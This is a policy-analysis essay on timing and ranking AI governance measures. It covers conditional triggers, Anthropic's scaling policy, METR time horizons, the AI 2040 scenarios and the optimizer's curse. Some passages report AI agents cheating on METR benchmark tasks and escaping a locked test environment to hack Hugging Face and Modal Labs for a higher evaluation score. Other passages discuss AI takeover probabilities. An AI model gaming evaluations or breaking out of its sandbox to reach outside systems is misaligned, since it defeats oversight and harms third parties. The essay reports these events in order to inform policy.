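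In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why waiting can be valuable even to someone who doesn't mind risk. They considered a natural area that a developer could build on now or later. A developer who waits can still build, but once the area is built on, nobody can restore it if it turns out to have been worth more untouched. Comparing only the expected benefits and costs of building today leaves out the value of being able to act on new information, so it favours building too soon.

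Governments can easily make the same mistake with AI measures. Suppose the measure in the example produced 16 units when needed instead of 10. Running it from now on would be worth 0.45 × 16 − 6, or 1.2 units, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But preparing it now and deploying it on a perfect trigger would be worth 0.45 × 13 − 1, or 4.85 units, which is 3.65 more than committing immediately.

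The argument for waiting holds only while waiting keeps options open. An undeveloped valley can still be developed later, but a government that delays hiring engineers may be unable to act when it wants to. Some AI developments, such as publishing a model that anyone can copy, are also irreversible, and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports acting earlier to prevent them.

Water planners turned this idea into a method for long-term decisions, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta as an example. Planners first estimate the conditions under which each policy would stop working, such as the rise in sea level at which a flood barrier would no longer be adequate. They then draw the policies as lines on a diagram like a metro map, which shows where a government can switch between them and which switches an early decision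 would rule out. Finally, they choose signposts (the measurements to watch) and triggers (the values at which somebody must act). Mengesha and colleagues want governments to revisit their AI plans in the same way, whenever conditions cross signposts agreed in advance.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described a conditional commitment in which an AI company promises to have specified safeguards in place if one of its models reaches a specified dangerous capability. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company must make sure that customers can't get this help. People who think such models are decades away can accept the promise as readily as people who expect them next year, since it requires little until the capability appears.

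Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In a review, Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to develop stronger safeguards. To meet the policy's third safety level, for example, it built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated that level's safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that laws in California, New York and the EU built on these frameworks.

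On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a much looser one. The new version no longer implies that the company will pause development if it can't keep the risks acceptable. Some of the stricter safeguards, including protection against model theft by foreign states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of non-binding safety goals.

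Anthropic reported that its trigger thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but mostly they didn't. It also concluded that no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

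Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have forced it to pay for expensive safeguards or even to pause. Williams and Freund discuss this problem, which Anthropic itself gave as a reason for the change. They also point to a footnote in the earlier policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the threshold without equivalent ones. They had already thought a pause unlikely. They first reacted negatively to the new policy, but came to prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

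In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the policy's revision.

The record supports a narrower conclusion than either side draws. The commitment that Anthropic carried out specified a detailed response, which the company could implement without outside help and at a cost it could bear. Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to work them out later. A planner who writes only "strong safeguards" in the right-hand column of the first table has not prepared a response. Governments should also avoid the conflict of interest that Williams and Freund describe by ensuring that whoever pays for the response does not decide whether the trigger has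 occurred.

### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose that governments avoid strict AI regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary, without fixing the response in advance. They see a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They argue that governments can't wait for certainty, because recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years.

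*Radical Optionality* recommends reporting duties for AI developers, protection for whistleblowers, and secure channels for sharing information with allies. It also proposes government testing of models before release, voluntary standards to prevent model theft, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. In an article about the essay, Bullock (2026) adds easier hiring of technical staff and cites Britain's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

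Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money or political effort governments put into such measures. In their view, a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify this "a thousand times over". That depends on how large the effect is. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion, has a 5% chance of working, and addresses a possible loss of $100 trillion. It breaks even if success would reduce the loss by only 0.02%. To repay its cost a thousand times over, it would have to reduce the loss by 20%, which is a lot to expect from a reporting rule. The argument can justify a large budget, but a ministry with 20 qualified people can't use it to decide which programme to start first.

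These measures are partly conditional, since Winter and Bullock accept that most of them would be redundant if AI progress plateaued. They also accept that preparation might no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers were appearing.

People who want strict rules now object that the strategy does too little, and Bullock replies that they should still prefer it to the status quo. Libertarians fear that an agency with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that abuse is possible, but expects companies to prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action. One reader of the article noted that the US Supreme Court had ruled a week earlier that the Federal Trade Commission was no longer politically independent, which makes it harder to build a stable expert staff.

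Another reader observed that the harder problem is deciding when to use the new powers. The essay leaves this mostly open, but acting too late can make preparing worse than not preparing at all. In the worked example, a government that prepares but always acts too late gets 0.45 × 2 − 1, or −0.1.

### How triggers fail

People may disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. One popular candidate for a trigger is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A trigger set at 24 hours would have fallen well inside that interval.

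In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. An agency whose trigger was a 24-hour time horizon would have had to choose a scoring rule while companies lobbied it about the result. It could avoid this by deciding beforehand how to score cheating and what to do if the measurement fails. Anthropic applied the safeguards for a threshold whenever it couldn't rule out that a model had crossed it.

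Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows that it can be unclear whether a trigger has been met. The February policy set the threshold at a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which is close to that level. Whether the model meets the threshold depends on how much of the speed-up one attributes to it. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by then, so the wording might matter too.

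A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. In METR's latest tests, models were still weak at work requiring judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates with data from inside two AI companies. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so a plan for job losses should probably use employment data. A benchmark may still suit a plan for defending against AI hackers, who can check whether an attack succeeded.

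Even an accurate trigger may come too late. Suppose an agency needs 18 months to prepare for a danger that appears when models can handle tasks of a certain length. The appliedAI Institute's web page gives a doubling time of about seven months for task length. At that rate, task length doubles about 2.6 times in 18 months, so the agency should set its trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous length. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, task length doubles five times in 18 months, and the agency should set its trigger at one thirty-second of the dangerous length. If it kept the one-sixth threshold, it would get about nine months' warning, half of what it needs.

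Finally, a trigger may be met without anyone being obliged to act. Mengesha and colleagues argue that governments must settle well in advance who will act, and with what authority and resources. They add that AI developers publish very different thresholds and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm when a model has crossed one. The next table uses invented details to show how a labour ministry might write a trigger for its job-loss plan.

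| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the signpost? | Weekly new claims for unemployment benefit from office workers |
| What is the trigger? | Claims stay above twice their three-year average for eight weeks |
| Who declares it? | The national statistics office, which does not pay for the plan |
| How quickly? | Within five working days |
| What happens next? | Income support starts 14 days later unless parliament votes to stop it |
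| When does it end? | After claims stay below 1.2 times the average for six months |

This trigger doesn't require proof that AI caused the job losses, which economists could debate for years. An ordinary recession might therefore set it off. But unemployed people would need the money then too, so this kind of false alarm would cost less than the 3 units in the worked example. The automatic start also means ministers who want to delay must do so in public.

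### Updating the weights

The scenario weights need their own rules, because every conditional measure depends on them. The appliedAI Institute plans to scan for important events every month, review its benchmarks and probabilities every quarter, and publish a new edition every year. When one of its listed "breakthrough triggers" occurs, the institute reviews the evidence within two weeks, reassesses the relevant technical driver and revises the probabilities. It publishes an explanation if a probability changes by more than five percentage points.

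Several of these triggers had arguably occurred by late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, well over 24 hours. METR has also investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

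| Trigger in the March document | Expected shift | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Several labs report that AI writes most of their code | Towards acceleration | Occurred before the document appeared |
| A documented case of AI substantially improving AI | Towards acceleration | Arguably occurred, with METR's study of Anthropic |
| METR time horizon above 24 hours | Towards acceleration | Occurred |
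| Over 90% on three agent benchmarks | Towards acceleration | Unclear, as the institute's page still shows early-2026 scores of 73 to 79% |
| A manufacturer announces 50,000 humanoid robots in use | Towards acceleration | Not on the institute's figures, which put 2025 shipments worldwide at 10,000–15,000 |
| Significant harm from an AI failure, or an official halt to development | Towards a plateau | Depends on whether the hacking incident counts as significant harm |

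In late November the appliedAI Institute's weights were still 5, 50 and 45%. The institute had listed no expert review since 6 August, so the weights did not yet reflect METR's November findings. The page was also still version 1.0, although the institute's rules call for a new version number after every quarterly review. A short note beside each review date could list the new evidence the experts had considered, so that readers know what the weights already take into account.

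Small changes in wording can also affect whether a trigger counts as met. The March document puts the 24-hour time horizon in the same trigger as the three benchmarks, but doesn't specify whether both conditions are necessary. The web version drops the time horizon and requires over 90% on all three benchmarks at the same time. It also requires AI to write most of the labs' *research* code, which is harder to establish. A trigger for agents could therefore count as met under the March list when it might not under the web version.

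Five points is not a large change. To raise acceleration from 45% to 50%, new evidence has to be only about 1.22 times as likely in the accelerated scenario as in the other two combined. If METR's study of Anthropic were twice as likely in an acceleration, the weight should rise to 62%:

(0.45 × 2) ÷ (0.45 × 2 + 0.55) = 0.62

The factor of two is a guess, and some of the evidence points the other way. Models' poor results on judgement and Naam's data from inside companies both fit continued progress better than a rapid acceleration. The institute already counted AI-written code at Anthropic as evidence when it chose 45%, so it shouldn't count it again. METR's study is new, however, and is a good reason to review the 45%.

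A change in the weights alters the decision on a measure only if it crosses a break-even point for that measure. In the worked example, preparing beats waiting only when the weight on acceleration is above about 39%, so a fall from 45% to 35% would reverse the decision. If the weight rose to 62%, preparing would still be best, at about 2.0, compared with 1.2 for waiting and 0.2 for running the measure from now on. Planners can record the break-even point next to each measure and, when the weights change, first recheck the measures that are close to their break-even points.

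The triggers also need revision. AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI before the institute published its list, so that trigger could not provide new information. A better trigger would be an event that is likely if progress accelerates and unlikely if it continues at the same pace, such as METR finding that progress had doubled at three or more companies.

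## Low-probability measures with large impact

In the example of a prepared emergency measure, preparation was worthwhile only if the chance of needing the measure was above about 39%. Low-probability measures fall far below thresholds like that, but they can still deserve effort if they would do enough good. The kind of effort depends on why their probability is low.

### Three reasons for a low probability

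A measure's chance of doing good is the product of three probabilities, so it is unlikely to do good if any one of them is small. The table uses invented numbers for three measures, each with an overall chance of about 1.4%.

| Measure | Need | Adoption given need | Effect given both | Chance of doing good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backup systems for hospitals, in case AI agents disable the cloud | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0144 |
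| An international limit on AI development | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.0144 |
| Research on detecting hidden goals in AI models | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0144 |

The backups are a form of insurance. Nobody should want to make them more likely to be needed, so the planner mostly has to decide what price is reasonable. If the backups would prevent 1,000 units of harm, buying them gains a government 0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 16 units, on average. They are a better purchase if they cost less or also help in an ordinary power cut. A government that cares most about the worst case may be willing to pay more than the equivalent of 16 units.

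Politics holds back the international limit. Improving its design to raise its chance of working from 60% to 70% would increase its value by only a sixth, whereas doubling its 3% chance of adoption would double its value. Advocates can try to persuade governments now. They can also prepare, for example by drafting a treaty and testing inspection equipment, so that governments can act quickly if the politics change. RAND's panel put comprehensive US federal action in this class, judging it unlikely within ten years.

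Lobbying would do little for the research programme, because governments would gladly fund it if it looked promising. The programme needs experiments, preferably in stages. Suppose the full programme costs 10 units and has a 2% chance of producing 400 units of benefit. It loses 2 units on average. If researchers instead start with a 1-unit pilot, and every approach that would eventually succeed passes it along with 8% of those that would fail, the government pays the other 9 units about 10% of the time. The expected net benefit is then 8 − 1 − 0.098 × 9, or about 6.1 units.

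In practice, many low-probability measures are unlikely to be adopted and could also fail after adoption. For example, a treaty that governments are unlikely to sign may also be hard to enforce, and a campaign that ignores enforcement may win a treaty that fails.

### The change in probability

A funder deciding where to spend money needs to know how much the money would change a measure's probability of adoption, which matters much more than the current probability. A campaign that raises the chance of adopting a measure with an impact of 100 from 2% to 3% is worth 0.01 × 100, or 1 unit. A campaign that raises the chance of adopting a measure with an impact of 5 from 50% to 70% is worth 0.20 × 5, which is also 1 unit. If the two campaigns cost the same, the funder has no reason to prefer the likelier measure. A measure that already has a 95% chance of adoption may be a poor choice, since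 no campaign can add more than five percentage points.

The estimate for the first measure is less reliable, however. The true rise could easily be anywhere between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, so the campaign could be worth anywhere between 0.1 and 2 units. Experience can't narrow this range much, because there will never be thousands of attempts at a treaty on AI. With a standard statistical test, researchers would need about 3,800 campaigns, and as many similar cases without a campaign, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%. They would need only about 90 of each to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, and state legislatures produce that many comparable bills in a year or two.

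Funders therefore have to reason about how a campaign would work. They might estimate the chance that governments come close to an agreement, and then the chance that the campaign secures one that would otherwise fail. If these are 10% and 5%, the campaign adds half a percentage point to the chance of an agreement. Both figures are still guesses, but a diplomat could criticise either, which is hard to do with a single estimate of "one point".

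### International limits on AI development

The most discussed long shot in AI policy is an agreement between governments to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, set out the case for one. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course. They compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

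| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for example under a stable world dictatorship. In the US National Project, the American government races to control AI development worldwide. In Light-Touch, private companies develop AI with little regulation, much as they do now. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold back because rivals might attack their AI projects.

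Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and Halt, which separates preparation from use, much like a conditional measure. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for stopping dangerous AI work, which they want countries to build now. The Halt is the decision to use it. They accept that people may disagree about whether a Halt is necessary, but think it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity should be able to stop. They also expect the machinery to help against terrorism and other threats, even if AI systems turn out to be easy to control.

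The ratings describe how dangerous each scenario would be, but the table doesn't give the probability of any of them. "Difficult to implement" appears among the disadvantages of the Off Switch but doesn't affect its row of low ratings. Someone allocating money by the table alone would put all of it into the top row.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests looking for routes to success that depend on the fewest conditions, and concludes from Barnett and Scher's report that the Off Switch does best by this standard. Counting conditions is a reasonable first check, but some conditions are much harder to meet than others. If the conditions are independent, a plan that needs five conditions with a 70% chance each has a 17% chance of success, compared with 4% for a plan that needs only two conditions with a 20% chance each.

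AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt so far to describe how an agreement could succeed. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence here means AI that is better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. *AI 2040* calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction".

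In the story, the two countries begin by declaring their AI chips, inspecting each other's data centres and pausing all new training. Research resumes a year later under rules that make almost all of it public, so that each side can see what the other is training. Other companies and countries can use the published methods to catch up, which keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. People's private use of AI models continues. Both countries put their new data centres where the rival could easily destroy or seize them, so that neither can use the extra computing power to race ahead if the deal collapses.

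AI Futures Project compares this plan with several alternatives, labelling them with letters as Marsh does but defining them somewhat differently. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the estimates from one of the supplements. Five of the authors estimated how likely each plan is to happen. Eli Lifland estimated the outcomes, assuming that the United States attempts the plan from early 2029. "Takeover" means that AI systems with goals of their own seize control.

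| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the lead for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
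| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

All five consider Plan D the most likely. Plan S, an indefinite shutdown of frontier development, is close to Barnett and Scher's Halt. *AI 2040* says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but that even a well-run shutdown would probably collapse within a decade or so. By then, safety researchers would have had only weaker systems to study, and would be less ready when the race resumed. Barnett and Scher agree with *AI 2040* that international limits are desirable, and disagree mainly about which version would last.

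With these figures, a funder can estimate what a change in probability is worth. Suppose a campaign moves three percentage points from Plan D to Plan A. The chance of avoiding takeover rises by:

0.03 × (72 − 25) = 1.41 percentage points

If the three percentage points come from Plan C+ instead, the gain is 0.03 × (72 − 45), or 0.81 points. This could happen if the campaign mainly won over people who would otherwise have worked for domestic regulation. A campaign that moved ten percentage points from Plan D to Plan C+ would gain 2 points without any agreement with China. Plan A has the best outcomes in the table, but the best use of money depends on which of these shifts is cheapest.

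Contributors to the same plan differ widely on how much a shift from Plan D to Plan A is worth. Hamamoto reports that their individual estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover range from 70 to 81% under Plan A and from 10 to 55% under Plan D, where Daniel Kokotajlo gives the 10% and Ryan Greenblatt the 55%. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A therefore raises that chance by at least 0.6 points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 0.26 points on Greenblatt's. Kokotajlo should thus be willing to spend more than twice as much as Greenblatt to promote the shift.

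As with the API restriction at the 2023 workshop, the plan may not cause the whole 47-point difference in outcomes between A and D. Some of it may reflect the general competence of a government able to negotiate Plan A.

### How the chances moved in July 2026

*AI 2040* appeared on 9 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a security evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, usually a leading supporter of fast progress. Altman later said on a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

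On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, it soon had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi points out that they are asking for preparation for coordination, not a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political situation. The government had already forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

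In a Lawfare podcast recorded on 3 August, the interviewer noted that the forecaster Kokotajlo had raised the chance of Plan A from 15% to 18% since the hacking incident and lowered the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo called the letter "very encouraging", because the companies had until recently been describing something like Plan D, and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

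The odds of Plan A rose by a factor of about 1.24, while those of Plan D fell by a larger factor, about 1.7. The events of July were apparently better evidence that the race would not continue unchanged than that governments would reach an agreement. Plan A can account for only three of the ten points that Plan D lost. If the other seven went to Plan C+, Lifland's figures imply that the shift to domestic regulation produced a gain of 1.4 points, as much as the shift to an international deal.

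The team's own proposals moved in the same direction. A week after the letter, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, listed four ways for the United States to start alone:

- A temporary pause on improving the most capable models.
- Minimum shares of each company's computing power for serving customers (perhaps 70%) and for published safety work (perhaps 25%).
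- A rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- A limit on the risk each company may create, which independent assessors would enforce.

The team's example of a risk limit is less than 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), so the exact limit would matter a great deal. The team calls all four proposals tentative. It argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable models and weaker methods to copy.

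In September Amodei published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. Hamamoto's list of developments up to late October includes no government decisions. The chance of Plan A had risen by a fifth of its original value because of an accident and some public statements, and it could fall again if interest fades.

An estimate can also seem to change because its definition has changed. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo from the last week of July, give a 5 to 20% chance for Plan A "or something like it". That looks higher than the supplement's 3 to 15%, but a looser definition could explain the difference even if the authors' views stayed the same.

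### The case for keeping long shots

The usual argument for these measures is that the stakes are enormous. Suppose, with an invented budget, that spending $100 million on inspection technology moves 0.1 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. On Lifland's figures, the chance of a takeover falls by 0.047 points, so each full point costs about $2 billion. Almost any government that believed those figures would consider this a bargain. For a government that thought the danger a hundred times smaller, each point would cost about $200 billion, and even that government might hesitate to refuse the spending.

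Preparing for a measure can also cost much less than carrying it out. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Engineers could build and test prototypes for far less. Some of the work, such as locating the chips or bringing more AI experts into government, would be useful even without a treaty. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, but that more preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

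Another reason to begin early is that a crisis can create a political opening. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that countries will need a long time to coordinate a slowdown, so if they start only when they need one, it will be too late. A day later, the post needed a new section on the employees' letter, which shows how quickly an opening can appear. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious accident in the next few years, and that governments would then have a 4% chance of agreeing on limits if they started from scratch, but a 10% chance if a tested plan already existed. The groundwork would raise the overall chance of adoption by 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 percentage points, even if it made no difference without an accident.

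A low-probability measure can be useful even if nobody adopts it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the plan as a "floor" for judging other proposals. If a politician wants to weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result is at least as good as Plan A. Planners can likewise use a low-probability measure to show how little the more popular ones would achieve.

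### The case against

The people and money devoted to a low-probability measure could go to other measures instead. In the Lawfare interview, Kokotajlo expressed a possible regret that almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* before the deal with China. Serious domestic regulation now seemed to Kokotajlo easier to get and a good way to make the deal more likely. Readers who took the story as a guide to priorities might have spent a year on diplomacy while domestic bills went without support.

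An unlikely proposal can also damage its supporters' credibility. *AI 2040* projects economic growth of about 50% in 2032 alone. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario with such growth "isn't really science fantasy". An official who shares that doubt may stop reading before the part about counting chips, even though the growth figure has little to do with whether inspectors can count them. Even a modest loss of trust can cancel the benefit of a campaign. In the earlier example, raising the chance of the larger measure from 2% to 3% was worth 1 unit. That gain would be cancelled if the campaign made its supporters look unserious and so reduced the chance of adopting the smaller measure from 50% to 30%.

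Some low-probability measures could do harm if they partly succeed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that an attempt at Plan A could fail by its own standards and also destroy things that the critic values. In the interview, Kokotajlo discussed the danger that the deal lasts a few years and then collapses, leaving the world with far more computing power than when it began. By his rough estimate, a hundred times as much computing power would make AI research about ten times as fast, so the renewed race could be more dangerous than the one the deal interrupted. The arrangements for destroying data centres are meant to prevent this, but they might also fail. A planner should therefore assign a broken agreement a negative value, not zero.

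The most general objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to multiply. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, and the highest figure for the chance of Plan A is five times the lowest. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, while the supplement's figures imply at least a 19% chance of takeover alone. Kokotajlo may have had a better version of the plan in mind, but the difference between the two figures is larger than the change in probability most campaigns could hope to achieve.

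A funder who refuses to multiply probability by impact, and so ignores long shots, has in effect set their value at zero. It is more useful to do a break-even check, which compares a measure's cost with the range of its estimated value. If a campaign costs 0.05 units and is worth between 0.1 and 2, the funder can go ahead without a better estimate. If it costs 0.5, the estimate is too imprecise to justify a confident answer either way.

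### The optimizer's curse

The option that ranks highest on a list of uncertain estimates turns out, on average, to be worse than estimated, even if every rater is honest and competent. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Options at the top of the list tend to be there partly because they are good and partly because somebody overestimated them.

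Suppose ten measures are each worth 10 units. Raters estimate each one separately, with errors that are as often too high as too low and have a standard deviation of 5 units. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 17.7, so a planner who picks that measure will overestimate its value by about 7.7 units on average. With 33 measures, as in the appliedAI Institute's inventory, the highest estimate would average about 20. If the errors had a standard deviation of only 1 unit, the highest of ten estimates would average about 11.5, an overestimate of only 1.5 units.

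Low-probability measures are the most likely to be misranked because their estimates are the noisiest. A measure rated at a 50% chance of adoption can be at most twice as likely as the raters thought, while one rated at 1% might really have a chance of 0.1% or 4%. Multiplying an overestimated probability by a huge impact can put a mediocre proposal at the top of the list.

The remedy is to move every estimate towards the value of a typical measure, and to move the noisier ones further:

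Adjusted value = typical value + weight × (raw estimate − typical value)

Weight = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

"Spread" is the standard deviation of the true values among similar measures, and "error" is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The formula is exact if the true values and the estimate errors both follow a bell curve. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, a typical measure is worth 10 units and the spread is 5.

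| Measure | Raw estimate | Error | Weight | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 18 | 3 | 0.74 | 15.9 |
| International limits | 30 | 15 | 0.10 | 12.0 |

International limits scored much higher than incident reporting before the adjustment but score lower after it. The adjustment also raises the scores of long shots that were rated low. If raters had given international limits only 2 units with the same error, the adjusted value would be 9.2, which is a reason not to drop a long shot because of one poor rating.

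Supporters of low-probability measures can fairly object to the spread of 5. If most ambitious measures achieve nothing and a few have very large effects, their true values vary far more than those of ordinary regulations. With a spread of 15, the weight on international limits rises to 0.5 and their adjusted value to 20, which again puts them ahead of incident reporting. The disagreement is then about how often very ambitious policies have succeeded, and planners can look for evidence of this in the history of arms control or environmental treaties.

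Better estimates can also change the ranking. If four independent groups rated international limits and their average was still 30, the error would fall from 15 to 7.5. With the original spread of 5, the adjusted value would be about 16.2, slightly above incident reporting. If all four groups had read *AI 2040*, though, they would share many of its mistakes, and the error would fall less. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) called for detailed scenarios for other plans too, because nobody had publicly worked through any of them in nearly as much depth. A planner with a small budget for low-probability measures could start by paying critics of Plan A to write a detailed scenario for another plan.

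## Combining the ratings into a ranking

A planner can rank measures by multiplying their impact and probability ratings, but must first replace words such as "high" with numbers. Suppose one measure has high impact and a 95% probability of need, while another has extreme impact and a 45% probability (both probabilities come from the appliedAI Institute's map). Which measure ranks higher depends on the numbers the planner chooses for "high" and "extreme".

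| "High" is worth | "Extreme" is worth | High impact at 95% | Extreme impact at 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2.85 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.5 | 45 |

The order reverses once "extreme" is worth more than about 2.1 times "high" (0.95 ÷ 0.45). The appliedAI Institute attaches no numbers to its impact scale and calls a measure's overall value a "qualitative synthesis" of impact, probability and urgency, so its readers could defend either order. A planner can avoid this ambiguity by asking each rater how many high-impact measures they would give up for one of extreme impact. If the answer is five, the second measure clearly ranks higher. If it is two, the measures are nearly equal and the planner should look for other reasons to choose.

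### Cox's case against grids

Risk analysts use similar grids, called risk matrices, to rank dangers by frequency and severity. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. Cox's results also apply to policy measures, because a measure's expected benefit is its probability times its impact, just as a danger's expected harm is its frequency times its severity.

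Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of dangers, perhaps less than 10%. Dangers in the same cell get the same rating, however much they differ. A matrix can also rate a smaller danger above a larger one.

Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. On a plot of probability against impact, points with the same product lie on a downward-sloping curve. The cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so the curve passes through several cells and no colouring can follow it exactly. Cox therefore set three modest conditions. Every danger in a red cell must be larger than every danger in a green one. A small rise in probability and impact must not move a danger straight from green to red. The colouring should also be consistent for at least red and green,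 so that equally large dangers don't end up in both. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid meets all three conditions: green in the left column and bottom row, red in the top right cell, and yellow in the other three.

Even this scheme can rank measures in the wrong order. Suppose both axes run from 0 to 1, with divisions at one-third and two-thirds. A measure with a probability of 0.95 and an impact of 0.32 falls in a green cell, with a product of about 0.30. A measure with 0.35 on both axes falls in the yellow middle cell, with a product of about 0.12. The grid ranks the yellow measure first, although the green measure's product is about two and a half times as large.

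Cox called matrices "worse than useless" for dangers whose frequency falls as their severity rises, because choosing at random would then give better results. In an invented example, a two-by-two grid is divided at 0.5 on each axis, and every measure's probability and impact add up to 0.75. A measure with a probability of 0.35 and an impact of 0.40 is low on both axes, so it gets the lowest rating, but its product is 0.14. A measure with 0.65 and 0.10 gets a medium rating because its probability is high, but its product is only 0.065. Every measure rated medium has a smaller product than every measure rated low, so the grid ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

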